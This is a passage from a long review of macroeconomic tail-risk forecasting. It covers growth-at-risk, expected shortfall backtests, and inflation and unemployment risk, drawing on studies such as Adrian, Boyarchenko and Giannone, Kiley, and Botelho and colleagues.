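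Dropping 2020 is not neutral either, because researchers choose to drop it based on its outcomes. The best approach is to report results with and without 2020 and show how the scores build up over time. Kobayashi and colleagues plot each model's cumulative score relative to a benchmark, so an advantage that comes from one month appears as a sudden jump.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average outcome beyond a quantile, such as average growth in the worst 10% of cases. Unlike the quantile itself, it measures how severe the outcomes in the tail are. Adding the 34 months from March 2020 to December 2022 to the earlier 168 leaves the 95th percentile of unemployment changes at +0.3 points, but raises the average increase beyond that level from between 0.4 and 0.5 points to about 1.5.

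No loss function is minimized by expected shortfall alone, so forecasters have to score it jointly with the quantile. Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026), in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, test it with an adjusted outcome. Let q be the forecast of the lower quantile and α its probability. The adjusted outcome is

q + (y − q)/α if the outcome y is below q, and

q otherwise.

If q is correct, the average of the adjusted outcome is the expected shortfall. With α = 0.1 and q at zero growth, a 2% fall in GDP becomes −20, while positive growth becomes zero. A backtest checks whether the gap between the adjusted outcome and the forecast is related to some test variable, such as financial conditions, which would mean the forecast has missed something.

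With many predictors, this test can reject a correct model because forecasters then need to penalize the coefficients, and the resulting bias in the coefficients affects the test. Du and colleagues correct the test by using only the part of the test variable that the model's predictors cannot explain, so that small errors in the coefficients have almost no effect. In simulations with 25 to 150 predictors, the conventional test rejected correct models between 11.5% and 39.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The corrected test rejected them between 3.0% and 8.5% of the time.

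But the corrected test may also miss real faults in small samples. With 250 observations, 75 of them used for evaluation, the test rejected a linear model at most 8.5% of the time when the true tail risk was nonlinear.

### Growth in the G7

Du and colleagues applied the test to year-on-year GDP growth in the G7 countries, forecast one quarter ahead, with α = 0.1. They evaluated forecasts for about 70 quarters per country, ending in 2019, using historical rather than real-time data. One model of expected shortfall used only past growth. The other could also draw on 60 financial and macroeconomic predictors, with a lasso penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

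For the United States, the lasso dropped all 60 extra predictors, so the two models gave identical forecasts. But the corrected test rejected the growth-only model (p = 0.0009, or 0.012 after adjusting for 14 tests), because financial conditions, investment growth and the term spread helped explain its errors. Using these three variables as candidate predictors reduced the model's squared error by 3.3%. That gain is only suggestive, since the researchers picked the variables after seeing the test results.

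In Canada, the correction changed one test of the larger model from a clear rejection (p = 0.0002) to no rejection (p = 0.81), and another from no rejection (p = 0.78) to a rejection (p = 0.006).

All these tests assume that the quantile forecasts are correct, which is doubtful in some countries. Growth should have been below the forecast quantile in 10% of quarters, but the actual share ranged from 7.1% in the United States to 22.9% in Italy. In 28 of the 70 Italian quarters, the growth-only model's forecast of expected shortfall was also above its quantile forecast, which cannot happen if both forecasts are correct.

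Even without the pandemic, single quarters had a large influence on the test results. One observation accounts for about 54% of the variation behind Canada's p-value of 0.006. For Germany, one accounts for 98% of the variation in a component of another test.

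## What does growth-at-risk research find?

Du and colleagues found in their tests that financial conditions helped explain the growth-only model's errors for the United States. Growth-at-risk research is largely about the link between financial conditions and future GDP growth. Its main finding is that when financial conditions tighten, the lower quantiles of future growth fall sharply while the upper quantiles barely move.

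### Origins

Growth-at-risk takes its name from value-at-risk, a finance term for the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability, such as 5%. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists increasingly applied the idea to the whole economy. In 2016, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt found that some measures of stress in the financial system predicted the lower tail of real activity but not the upper tail.

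Most later work follows Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone's *Vulnerable Growth* (2019), which first appeared as a New York Fed staff report in 2016. The paper estimates the distribution of future growth by running a set of quantile regressions and then fitting a smooth curve to the estimated quantiles.

### Step one: quantile regressions

Adrian and colleagues use US data from 1973 to 2015 and two predictors. One is GDP growth in the current quarter. The other is the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), a weighted average of 105 measures of money, debt and equity markets and the banking system. A positive value means that conditions are tighter than average. For each quantile, the model is

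conditional quantile of growth = a + b × current growth + c × NFCI,

where the outcome is average annualized growth over the next quarter or the next four quarters.

The slope on current growth is similar at every quantile, so a strong quarter raises the whole forecast distribution by about the same amount. The slope on the NFCI varies a lot across quantiles and is most negative in the lower tail. To test whether this variation was due to chance, Adrian and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from a linear model in which the true slope is the same at every quantile. The actual NFCI slopes in both tails differed from the least-squares slope by more than would be expected from chance in the simulations.

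These slopes depend on few observations. Liberty Street Economics' *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a blog post by the same economists, points out that growth and the NFCI are largely uncorrelated in normal times, and that the negative least-squares slope comes mainly from periods of extremely tight financial conditions. *Specification choices in quantile regression for empirical macroeconomics* cites a rule of thumb that specialized methods are needed when the quantile level times the number of observations, divided by the number of coefficients, is below 15 or 20. For the 5th percentile with 40 years of quarterly data and three coefficients, the result is about 2.7.

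### Why the upper quantiles barely move

Tighter financial conditions are associated with a lower median and a wider distribution of future GDP growth. Both changes push the lower tail down, but they roughly cancel out in the upper tail.

Suppose growth follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its 5th percentile is 0.5% and its 95th is 5.5%. If tighter conditions reduce the mean to 1% and raise the standard deviation to 2.7 points, the 5th percentile falls to −3.4%, while the 95th is still about 5.4%. (The numbers are invented.)

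The distribution in this example is always symmetric, so the lower tail can move without skewness. Adrian and colleagues obtained much the same quantiles from a model of this kind, with normal shocks and a mean and variance that depend on the predictors. Researchers disagree about whether the shape of the distribution changes in any other predictable way.

### Step two: a skewed t-distribution

The regressions produce separate quantiles, which can be noisy and can cross. Adrian and colleagues therefore fit a skewed t-distribution in each quarter. It has four parameters: location, scale, the fatness of the tails, and a shape parameter that controls the skew. They choose the values that minimize

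sum of (estimated quantile − quantile of the fitted distribution)²

over the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles. With four parameters and four targets, the fitted curve can usually pass through all the estimated quantiles, and its own quantiles cannot cross. A forecaster can then calculate other quantities from it, such as expected shortfall or the probability that GDP will shrink. However, everything below the 5th percentile depends on the assumed curve, because the regressions provide no target there.

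The predicted distribution of growth varies over time mainly in location and scale. In the last quarter of 2008, adding the NFCI to a model with growth alone lowered the mean, widened the distribution and lengthened the lower tail. In the second quarter of 2006, adding it narrowed the distribution. Financial conditions were still easy then, so the model showed little risk for the following year.

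### Out-of-sample results

For an out-of-sample test, Adrian and colleagues estimated the model on data up to 1992 and made their forecasts, then repeated the process with one more quarter of data each time until 2015. They used revised data, not real-time data. The quantiles were almost identical to those estimated from the full sample, even around 2008, when the earlier data contained no comparable crisis.

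Adding the NFCI to a model that used only current growth often increased the predicted probability density at the actual outcome and rarely reduced it. Coverage was within the error bands in the lower tail but not in the centre of the distribution. But the test period has only 92 quarters, too few to check a 5th percentile closely.

In *Growth-at-Risk is Investment-at-Risk*, Amburgey and McCracken (2023) ran a stricter test with real-time data, including reconstructed versions of the NFCI for the years before 2011. The table shows how adding the NFCI to a model that uses only past growth changes the average pinball loss of GDP forecasts from 1988 to 2019.

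| Quantile | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | −46.0% | −45.7% |
| 10th | −35.7% | −44.3% |
| Median | +9.5% | +9.4% |
| 90th | +2.9% | +8.0% |
| 95th | +2.7% | +4.8% |

The improvements in the lower tail are large and statistically significant. Elsewhere in the distribution, the NFCI made the forecasts somewhat worse, though only the one-quarter median result is clearly significant. The lower-tail improvements are the best evidence here that financial conditions contain information about downside risk, but the comparison is with a growth-only model, not with a constant. Since only about six of the 127 quarters should fall below the 5th percentile, the 2008 crisis could account for much of the gain.

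In *Reassessing the Dependence Between Economic Growth and Financial Conditions since 1973*, Chernis, Coe and Vahey (2022) reproduced the original findings with the same method and sample. When they extended the data to the third quarter of 2021, the key coefficients shrank. The extreme growth rates of 2020 enter this model as predictors as well as outcomes, so pinball loss only partly protects the estimates from them.

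### Safer now, riskier later

Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, extended the approach to 11 advanced economies and to horizons up to three years. The term structure is how growth-at-risk varies with the forecast horizon. Most of their data run from 1973 to 2017.

The financial conditions index combines up to 17 measures, such as corporate bond spreads and stock market volatility. It has a standard deviation of about one, and higher values mean tighter conditions. The other predictors are current growth, inflation, recent growth in credit relative to GDP, and an indicator for credit booms. A boom is a quarter in which financial conditions are among the loosest 30% for that country and credit growth is among the highest 30%. About 8% of observations are booms.

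The table gives the estimated effects on the 5th percentile of average annualized growth, in percentage points. Estimates in brackets are not significant at the 10% level.

| Quarters ahead | Financial conditions one unit tighter | Credit boom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.86 | (+0.16) |
| 4 | −0.74 | (−0.11) |
| 6 | −0.35 | −2.25 |
| 8 | (0.00) | −2.03 |
| 10 | +0.23 | −1.04 |
| 12 | +0.24 | (−0.26) |

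The effect of financial conditions changes sign after about two years. Compared with average conditions, an index value of −1.4, which is looser than about 90% of the observations, raises growth-at-risk by 1.2 points over the next two quarters but lowers it by 0.3 points over the next ten quarters. A credit boom lowers the ten-quarter figure by another point. Because the outcome is average growth over the whole period, the later damage in the bad tail must outweigh the early benefit.

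Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues estimate that when financial conditions are in their loosest tenth and credit is booming, growth-at-risk falls from about −0.5% at short horizons to below −2% at two years. With middling conditions, it is about −0.5% at the longer horizons. Median growth after loose conditions and a credit boom is about half a point higher at first and slightly lower after a year, so it does little to offset the added downside risk. When conditions are in their tightest tenth, growth-at-risk starts below −6% and then recovers to about the same level as after middling conditions.

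The main result of the original US study also holds in this larger sample. At a four-quarter horizon, the forecast 5th percentile has a standard deviation over time of 1.23 points, compared with 0.36 for the 95th. The evidence for a trade-off between early and later risk is less robust. The trade-off is weaker, though still present, when 2005 to 2009 are excluded, and the change of sign is less certain in US data alone.

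A May 2018 draft also covered ten emerging economies, including Brazil, China and India, mostly with data from 1996. Loose conditions again reduced risk at first and increased it later. Credit booms had smaller effects than in the advanced economies, and they came sooner, after two to six quarters. The published paper omits these countries.

### Why the lower tail moves

The usual explanation is that the balance sheets of borrowers and lenders amplify bad shocks. Suppose a firm has assets worth 100 and debts of 80, so its net worth is 20. If asset prices fall by 10%, its net worth halves. A firm with the same assets but debts of 40 would lose only a sixth of its net worth. Lenders charge higher interest to a firm with little net worth, or refuse to lend to it, so it invests less. Lower investment weakens the economy and can push asset prices down again.

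Lenders have the same problem. Losses bring a bank closer to its regulatory capital requirement or its own risk limits, so it lends less and may sell assets, which pushes asset prices down further. When firms and banks have plenty of net worth, these limits do not bind and the same shock does much less harm. A credit crunch can therefore reduce growth by much more than easy credit can raise it.

The same reasoning could explain the trade-off over time. Low volatility and cheap credit encourage households, firms and banks to take on more debt, which leaves them more exposed when a shock arrives. Economists call this the volatility paradox.

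Loria, Matthes and Zhang (2022), in *Assessing Macroeconomic Tail Risk*, show that amplification can produce the right pattern. They simulated an economic model in which a shock can set off a bank run if banks are already weak. In quantile regressions on the simulated data, the slope of GDP growth on the credit spread is −2.64 at the 10th percentile, −1.32 at the median and +0.45 at the 90th percentile.

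A simpler explanation is that financial markets react to bad news faster than GDP does, so financial conditions would signal trouble rather than cause it. One of the two arguments Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues offer against this is that if markets were only reacting early to news, there would be no reason for loose conditions to be more dangerous when credit has grown quickly.

Their other argument uses market-based estimates of banks' default risk in nine countries from 1999 to 2015. They removed the movements that banks had in common, which left shocks specific to individual banks. Some banks are so large that these shocks affect the national average. The method assumes that the shocks are unrelated to anything else happening in the economy. Changes in bank risk caused by these shocks affected the 5th percentile in the same pattern as the financial conditions index. When bank risk was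 low, the risk to growth was lower at first and higher later.

This suggests a causal effect. However, the period is short and includes the global financial crisis, and trouble at a very large bank may reflect national problems that the method did not fully remove. Whether the effect is causal matters more for policy than for forecasting, because forecasters can use a timely signal even if it causes nothing.

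### Which shocks move the tail

Loria and colleagues also asked whether a single type of shock causes the asymmetry. Using monthly data from 1973 to 2019, they estimated quantiles of growth over the next year from two factors, one summarizing financial conditions and the other economic activity. They then measured how these quantiles respond to an unexpected tightening of monetary policy and to a jump in credit spreads.

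Over the first year, the 10th percentile falls on average 2.6 times as much as the median after the monetary shock and 2.7 times as much after the credit shock. Loria and colleagues conclude that this asymmetry comes from how shocks spread through the economy, whatever their source.

Their method partly guarantees this similarity. The estimated quantiles are weighted sums of the same two factors, so any two shocks that move the factors in similar proportions will give similar ratios. A version that puts the shocks directly into the quantile regressions gives similar results, which partly answers this objection. But both shocks work largely through the cost and supply of credit, so the results may not carry over to a shock that closes shops and factories directly.

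Loria and colleagues also report that weak economic activity worsens the lower tail of the growth distribution when they measure activity with a broad factor rather than GDP growth alone. The original study may therefore have understated how informative non-financial data are about downside risk.

### Which part of GDP carries the risk

Amburgey and McCracken broke US growth-at-risk down into consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. They estimated how fast each component would grow on average if GDP growth were in its lowest 5%, and multiplied that rate by the component's share of GDP.

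Investment is only about 15% of GDP, but it accounts for 91% of the negative contributions one quarter ahead and 87% four quarters ahead. Before the 2008 recession, the one-quarter forecast in this scenario had investment falling at an annual rate of roughly 70%. With investment at 15% of GDP, that fall takes about 10 percentage points off GDP growth. Consumption accounts for 7% and 13% of the negative contributions at the two horizons respectively, mostly from the same recession.

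Investment dominates partly because it is about six times as volatile as consumption. It also dominates when the model excludes the NFCI, so the breakdown alone is not evidence for a financial mechanism. The breakdown shows which components account for the fall in GDP in a bad quarter, but it does not identify the cause.

Splitting the NFCI into leverage, credit and risk gives more direct support for the balance-sheet explanation. With a lasso penalty, leverage was the first of the three to enter the model for the 5th percentile of GDP, consumption and investment, although the regressions were in-sample. The pandemic recession had a different composition. When Amburgey and McCracken applied their method to 2020, consumer services made a meaningful negative contribution for the first time, because governments had closed many of the businesses that provide them.

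### Inflation-at-risk

Both tails of the inflation forecast matter, because a central bank that aims for 2% has reason to worry about 8% inflation and about falling prices, which make debts harder to repay. Lopez-Salido and Loria (2024), in *Inflation at risk*, found in a panel of OECD countries that the tails of the forecast distribution varied considerably even while average inflation was low and stable. They use a method similar to the one for growth, fitting a skewed t-distribution to the results of quantile regressions. In US and euro area data, they associate tight financial conditions with a greater risk of very low inflation.

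*Tail forecasts of inflation using time-varying parameter quantile regressions* (Pfarrhofer, 2021) uses a model with no economic predictors. Each quantile of inflation drifts over time, and shrinkage limits its movement unless the data clearly support a change. The data cover consumer prices in the United States from 1948, the United Kingdom from 1960 and the euro area from 1990, all up to the end of 2020.

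One quarter ahead, the model was about as accurate as a random walk with stochastic volatility and less accurate than two models built around average inflation. At longer horizons, the model performed well and often forecast the tails best. Slow-moving quantiles don't capture much of the short-term variation in inflation, which makes forecasts less accurate one quarter ahead but matters less a year or more ahead.

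During the sample, the greater danger shifted from high inflation to low inflation. In the United States, most of the highest inflation rates came in the late 1970s and early 1980s. After 1987, inflation was sometimes in the lowest 10% of observations but never in the highest 10%, and it fell to an annualized rate of −9.3% during the 2007–09 recession. In the United Kingdom, inflation reached an annualized 36.1% in 1975, but after 1992 all the extreme observations were low. A forecaster who looked only at those later decades might have stopped worrying about high inflation just before it surged in 2021 and 2022.

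## How is the risk of rising unemployment forecast?

Unlike inflation risk, unemployment risk lies mainly in the upper tail. The useful predictors seem to depend on the forecast horizon. Economic activity is usually the best predictor for the current quarter, while financial conditions matter more over the next year and debt matters more over three years.

### Fast rises and slow falls

Unemployment rises much faster than it falls. *Labour at risk*, a European Central Bank working paper by Botelho, Foroni and Renzetti, reports that since 1948 the US rate has risen by an average of 0.34 percentage points a month in recessions and fallen by 0.06 points a month in expansions. Excluding the pandemic, the averages are 0.25 and 0.04 points. In the euro area, unemployment has risen by 0.09 to 0.16 points a month in recessions since 2008, and has usually fallen by 0.03 to 0.06 points a month in expansions.

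Changes in unemployment have a long upper tail. One explanation is that a firm can dismiss many workers at once but has to find new ones one at a time. Another is that employers rarely cut wages, so they cut jobs instead. Because of this tail, a forecaster who puts symmetric error bands around a mean forecast will tend to understate the chance of a large rise and overstate the chance of a large fall.

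The pandemic made this asymmetry harder to detect statistically. The skewness of monthly changes is significant in US data up to December 2019, but not in data up to September 2022, which include the largest rise on record. The test statistic for the longer sample is 0.99. A single very large observation probably pushes the statistic towards 1, as in the tests of equal accuracy.

### Levels, changes and forecast errors

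A forecaster can target the future unemployment rate or its change from today. Since today's rate is known, the two are closely linked:

quantile of the future rate = today's rate + quantile of the change.

A linear quantile regression that includes today's unemployment rate as a predictor gives equivalent forecasts whether it predicts the future rate or the change from today's rate. Only the coefficient on today's rate differs, by exactly one. For example, Ahn and Nguyen (2025), in *Who's at Risk?*, estimate that when unemployment is one percentage point higher today, the 80th percentile of its change over the next three years is 0.37 points lower, so the 80th percentile of the future rate is 0.63 points higher.

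Whether a model forecasts the level of the unemployment rate or its change affects how hard a constant benchmark is to beat. From 1992 to 2018, the 95th percentile of the unemployment rate was about 9.5%. That is a poor forecast for next year when the rate is 4%, so almost any model will beat it. A constant quantile of the change is harder to beat because it is added to today's rate. The choice also affects what a penalty on the coefficients does: it pulls a forecast of the level towards a long-run quantile, and a forecast of the change towards today's rate plus a constant.

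Ahn and Nguyen use changes in unemployment partly because they compare groups of workers whose unemployment rates differ permanently. Changes are also the natural counterpart of GDP growth. A third option is to forecast how far unemployment will be from a published point forecast.

### One year ahead and three years ahead

In *Unemployment Risk*, Kiley (2022) compared the risk of a large rise in US unemployment over one year and over three years, mainly with quantile regressions. Over one year, the risk was closely tied to corporate bond spreads and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates). Over three years, these mattered little, and the risk was high when credit was growing quickly and unemployment was low.

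The earlier version, Kiley's *Unemployment Risk* (2018), also emphasizes inflation, which contributed a lot to the risk in the 1970s and early 1980s. Credit has been more important since then. In that version, the upper quantiles varied more over time than the median or the lower quantiles, much as the lower quantiles vary most for GDP growth.

Ahn and Nguyen extended Kiley's model and also found large differences between the two horizons. The table shows how much the 80th percentile of the change in unemployment moves, in percentage points, when a predictor is one unit higher. The estimate in brackets is not significant at the 10% level.

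| Predictor | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness of financial conditions | +0.78 | −0.30 |
| Debt of households and non-financial firms | +0.30 | +1.58 |
| Inflation | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Current unemployment rate | −0.28 | −0.37 |
| Gap between 10-year and 2-year interest rates | +0.38 | (−0.05) |

The first two predictors are indices with a standard deviation of one. The effect of financial conditions changes sign between the horizons, as it does in the growth-at-risk estimates of Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues.

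A flat or inverted yield curve, meaning a small or negative gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, usually precedes recessions. Kiley's estimates likewise associate a smaller gap with a greater risk of rising unemployment, but Ahn and Nguyen's one-year estimate has the opposite sign. The two studies measure the gap with different interest rates and control for different financial variables, so their coefficients are not strictly comparable.

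These estimates are also less certain than their small standard errors suggest. Ahn and Nguyen have 45 years of monthly data, but three-year changes measured in consecutive months overlap almost completely, and 45 years contain only 15 separate three-year periods.

### Is low unemployment a warning sign?

Cook and Doh's Kansas City Fed study, which covers 1992 to 2018 and focuses on unemployment three years ahead, seems to contradict Kiley. They conclude that the risk of unexpectedly high unemployment generally falls when unemployment is low.

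Part of the difference comes from whether the forecast concerns the level of unemployment or the size of its increase. The latest forecast, from the end of 2018, gave a 15% probability that unemployment would be above 4.2% in 2021. A little over a year earlier, the model had given a probability above 50% that it would exceed 4.2% in 2020. Between the two forecasts, the actual rate fell from about 4.3% to 3.8%, so unemployment would then have to rise to exceed 4.2%. Low unemployment can make it less likely that unemployment will exceed a given rate, while making a large increase more likely.

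Kiley judged in 2018 that the risk of a rise in unemployment had returned to a historically typical level, whereas Cook and Doh called it rather limited a year later. The distinction between forecasting levels and changes does not fully explain this difference, because Cook and Doh also look at the gap between the 95th percentile and the median, which is the same for both and narrowed as unemployment fell. Their sample contains only two recessions, while the sample in Kiley's 2018 version starts in 1960, according to Brookings' *Hutchins Roundup*.

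Unemployment in the last quarter of 2021 was almost exactly at Cook and Doh's threshold, despite the slump of 2020. A forecast for a date three years ahead does not cover the period in between, so a slump that begins and ends within those three years has little effect on its score.

Cook and Doh found that adding credit and inflation to their labour market indicators reduced pinball loss at each of the 15 quantiles from the 85th to the 99th except the 93rd, 94th and 95th. They do not describe this as an out-of-sample test. The additions made little difference to the latest forecast, which gave a probability of 15% with them and 17% without them.

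The choice of predictors made a much bigger difference in 2022. Kiley (2022), in *Financial and Macroeconomic Indicators of Recession Risk*, used logistic regression to estimate the probability that the unemployment rate would rise by more than 0.75 percentage points over four quarters. This threshold is the 80th percentile of such changes from 1965 to 2019. Quantile regression instead starts with a chosen probability and estimates the corresponding rise.

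In March 2022, the forecast probability of an unusual rise in unemployment was about 5% when the bond spread and the yield curve were the only predictors. Adding the unemployment rate and inflation raised it above 50%. The larger model gave a 67% probability of a similarly unusual rise over eight quarters. Unemployment was 3.6% at the time and stayed below 4% for the next two years.

A single outcome cannot show that a 67% probability was wrong. But a forecaster in 2022 had little basis for choosing between the models. The larger model fitted past data better, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit for such models) of 0.45 at four quarters, compared with 0.38 for the smaller one. However, as Kiley warned, the data contained only seven episodes of large increases in unemployment, and all the estimates were in-sample.

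### Risks around a consensus forecast

The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks forecasters each quarter for their predictions of US unemployment up to four quarters ahead. Adams, Adrian and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting macroeconomic risks*, take the median answer as a consensus and estimate the risks around it. They first run quantile regressions of the consensus forecast's errors on financial conditions, measured by the NFCI. They then add the result back:

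quantile of unemployment = consensus forecast + quantile of the error.

In a hypothetical example, the consensus forecast for next year's unemployment rate is 5%, financial conditions are average, and the 95th percentile of the forecast error is +1.5 points. The 95th percentile of unemployment is therefore 6.5%. If the NFCI rises by one unit and this raises the 95th percentile of the error by 0.8 points, the 95th percentile of unemployment rises to 7.3%, even if the consensus has not moved. In practice the consensus usually rises too, which pushes the upper quantile up further.

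In the working-paper version, Adams, Adrian and colleagues' *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks* (2020), tighter financial conditions substantially raise the 95th percentile of the error in professional forecasts of unemployment and have almost no effect on the 5th. They also raise the average error, which means the forecasters did not fully account for financial conditions when forecasting unemployment, although the same test found no such failure for growth or inflation. Some of the method's benefit for unemployment may therefore come from correcting the point forecast rather than from estimating the tail better.

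Adams and colleagues tested the method out of sample from 1992, using revised data. Their benchmark used the distribution of past errors around the consensus forecast, without the NFCI. Four quarters ahead, the NFCI improved the average log score for unemployment by 0.138 (standard error 0.050), which is equivalent to a forecast density about 15% higher at the actual outcome. The improvement was larger than for growth (0.012) or inflation (0.040). One quarter ahead, the improvement for unemployment was 0.049 and not statistically significant.

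Much of the gain came from calm periods, when easy financial conditions justified a narrower range than past errors implied. During crises, both methods assigned a low probability to what happened, and the difference between them was smaller. The log score also measures accuracy across the whole distribution, not just for sharp rises in unemployment. The result is therefore good evidence that risk around the consensus varies predictably, but weaker evidence that the method can signal sharp rises in advance. The New York Fed now publishes monthly Outlook-at-Risk estimates based on this approach.

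### Daily nowcasts

Chuliá, Garrón and Uribe (2022), in *Monitoring daily unemployment at risk*, adapted the consensus method to produce nowcasts, which are estimates for the current period made before the official figures are out, and to update them every day. They replaced the NFCI with the Aruoba–Diebold–Scotti (ADS) index, a daily measure of US business conditions. Their regressions use a year of daily values, weighted by a smooth curve that fades to zero for older days. This leaves very few coefficients to estimate, compared with about 240 if each day had its own.

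From 1992 to 2019, adding the ADS index of business conditions to forecasts based only on past errors improved the log score by 0.14 to 0.18. These forecasts were made at five points in the quarter, from 60 days before its end to its last day. Adding any of three daily financial measures (the yield curve, a credit spread or stock market volatility) made the score slightly or substantially worse. Direct measures of economic activity seem more useful than financial measures for forecasting unemployment in the current quarter.

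Adding the four quarters of 2020 reversed the result. The ADS nowcast then scored worse than the benchmark at four of the five points, by 0.16 to 0.98, and better only at 40 days, by 0.05. On the last day of the quarter, its total advantage was about 18 across the 112 quarters before 2020, and including 2020 turned this into a deficit of about 19.

Chuliá and colleagues conclude that the ADS index is the best of the daily predictors in both periods, but their scores support this only up to 2019. With 2020 included, the credit spread scored better than the ADS index at every point except 40 days. The average scores do not show whether the ADS nowcasts put too little probability on the second-quarter jump in unemployment or overshot afterwards, because the log score penalizes both. The nowcast distribution shifted sharply upwards after the outbreak, but it was still not well calibrated.

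### Changing volatility and skewness

Botelho and colleagues forecast the whole distribution at once, instead of one quantile at a time, using a monthly VAR with three variables: the change in unemployment, an index of economic activity and an index of financial stress. They define "labour at risk" as the 80th percentile of the change in unemployment over the next month, quarter or year.

Two features of the shocks can change over time. Stochastic volatility lets their typical size vary, and a shape parameter makes the distribution lean one way or the other. When the parameter is positive, large rises in unemployment are more likely than large falls. For unemployment shocks, it evolves as

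shape this month = a × shape last month + b × last month's activity and financial conditions + constant + noise.

The parameter is positive on average and tends to rise in recessions. But the evidence that activity and financial conditions drive it is weak. Although the estimates of b have the expected signs, the ranges around them include zero in both the euro area and the United States.

The table shows average pinball loss for US forecasts one year ahead, from January 1999 to September 2022. Lower is better.

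| Model | 5th percentile | 80th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR with constant volatility | 0.214 | 0.524 | 0.330 |
| VAR with stochastic volatility | 0.087 | 0.511 | 0.381 |
| VAR with changing volatility and skewness | 0.084 | 0.509 | 0.378 |
| Quantile regression | 0.195 | 0.436 | 0.322 |

Quantile regression did best in the upper tail, which matters most for unemployment, but did much worse than the two more flexible VARs in the lower tail. The results were broadly the same at the shorter US horizons. In the euro area, quantile regression was best at the 80th percentile one quarter and one year ahead, but the constant-volatility VAR was best at the 95th percentile one year ahead.

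The US ranking depends heavily on the pandemic. If a model's 95th-percentile forecast for the change in April 2020 was +1 point, its loss for that month would be about 8.9, which adds 0.031 to an average over 285 months. Quantile regression's average loss at this quantile, one month ahead, was 0.051, so a single month could account for more than half of it.

The VAR can also forecast joint risks. Botelho and colleagues estimated the probability that inflation would exceed 4% while unemployment rose by more than 0.5 points over a year. For the euro area, this probability reached about 10% in December 2008 and a similar level for December 2022. The risk came more from unemployment in 2008 and more from inflation in 2022. Schick and Opschoor (2026) also model joint risks to growth, inflation and unemployment in *Multivariate Economic Tail Risk and Scenario Analysis*. They report that density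 forecasts are significantly more accurate when the mean incorporates the professional forecasters' consensus.

### Inflation and different groups of workers

Ahn and Nguyen mainly ask how inflation affects the unemployment risk of different groups. An ordinary quantile regression cannot show causation, because the same shock may raise both inflation and unemployment. They therefore use instrumental variables, which isolate the part of inflation that comes from a particular source. Their instruments come from earlier work that sorts more than 100 categories of consumer spending into demand-driven and supply-driven groups. The cause is probably demand if prices and quantities in a category unexpectedly move in the same direction, and probably supply if they move in opposite directions.

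For the whole workforce, one extra point of supply-driven inflation raises the 80th percentile of the one-year change in unemployment by 0.23 points, while demand-driven inflation has almost no effect. Over three years, supply-driven inflation raises the 80th percentile by 0.19 points and demand-driven inflation raises it by 0.25 points.

One extra point of supply-driven inflation raises the one-year figure by about 0.5 points for Black workers and 0.2 for White workers. Over three years, the effects are about 0.6 and 0.2. Demand-driven inflation also has a larger effect on Black workers, but only over three years. Some of this gap reflects higher average unemployment among Black workers, at 11.5% compared with 5.2% for White workers. The one-year effects are similar in proportion to these averages.

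Supply-driven inflation also raises unemployment from job losses and lowers unemployment from quits. Ahn and Nguyen suggest that workers become less willing to leave a job when prices are rising.

The causal interpretation requires supply and demand shocks to affect unemployment only through inflation, after controlling for the other predictors. That is doubtful, because a shortage of parts can stop a factory and raise prices at the same time, and strong demand creates jobs directly. The estimates are more convincing as evidence that inflation helps predict who is at risk than as a measure of what would happen if a central bank reduced inflation.

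### How the samples treat 2020

Most of the evidence on these predictors comes from before the pandemic.

| Study | Data | Treatment of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Kiley, 2018 version | 1960–2017 | Not in the sample |
| Kansas City Fed | 1992–2018 | Not in the sample |
| Adams and colleagues, 2020 version | 1971–2018 | Not in the sample |
| Kiley, recession-risk note | 1965–2019 | Excluded, with very similar results when included |
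| Chuliá and colleagues | 1969–2020 | Included, with scores reported both ways |
| Ahn and Nguyen | June 1976–June 2021 | Included, with no separate term for the pandemic |
| Botelho and colleagues | US from 1971, euro area from 1999, both to September 2022 | Included, with separate terms for March to July 2020 in the US skewness equation |

Kiley's recession-risk estimates probably changed little because the outcome in a logistic regression is only whether unemployment rose by more than 0.75 percentage points, so a rise of 10 points counts the same as a rise of one. Ahn and Nguyen's estimates are more sensitive to the 2020 data because one of their predictors is the current unemployment rate, which was extreme that year.

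## Is there anything to forecast beyond the mean and the variance?

A model of tail risk is worth its extra complexity only if it adds information to a good forecast of average growth. Some critics of growth-at-risk conclude that forecasters can estimate only the mean with any precision. Others accept that risk rises and falls, but attribute this to changes in the mean and the variance, which standard time-series models can also track.

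### Imprecise estimates of everything but the mean

Statisticians describe the shape of a distribution by its moments. The mean is its centre, the variance measures its spread, skewness measures how far it leans to one side, and kurtosis measures how fat its tails are.

In *When is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tested which of these moments forecasters can estimate in the United States and 12 other advanced economies. They condensed each country's data into a global factor, which is what real, price and financial series have in common, and a financial factor, which is what the financial series share beyond that. They separated the two because the NFCI moves closely with an index of real activity that contains no financial data. If adding the NFCI improves a forecast, the improvement may therefore come from information that employment and production figures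 also contain.

Their main model assumes that next quarter's growth follows a skewed t-distribution. Its location depends on the predictors:

location = a + b × current growth + c × global factor + d × financial factor.

Similar equations determine the logarithm of the scale and the shape parameter. The estimation method gives a range of uncertainty for every moment in every quarter from 1975 to 2019.

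In US data, the mean varies a lot over time and its 90% range is fairly narrow. The ranges for the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis are wide, and the standard deviation is especially uncertain in the quarters when it seems to move most. The probability that GDP will shrink next quarter also varies a lot, but almost entirely because the mean moves. The probability that growth will be below its own forecast mean hardly changes. Expected shortfall also varies a lot, but much less after subtracting the mean. Results for four-quarter forecasts and for the other countries are similar.

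Even the average skewness of US growth is uncertain. The data since 1975 fit a low mean with positive skewness about as well as a high mean with negative skewness. If the sample starts in 1980 instead, the skewness is clearly negative.

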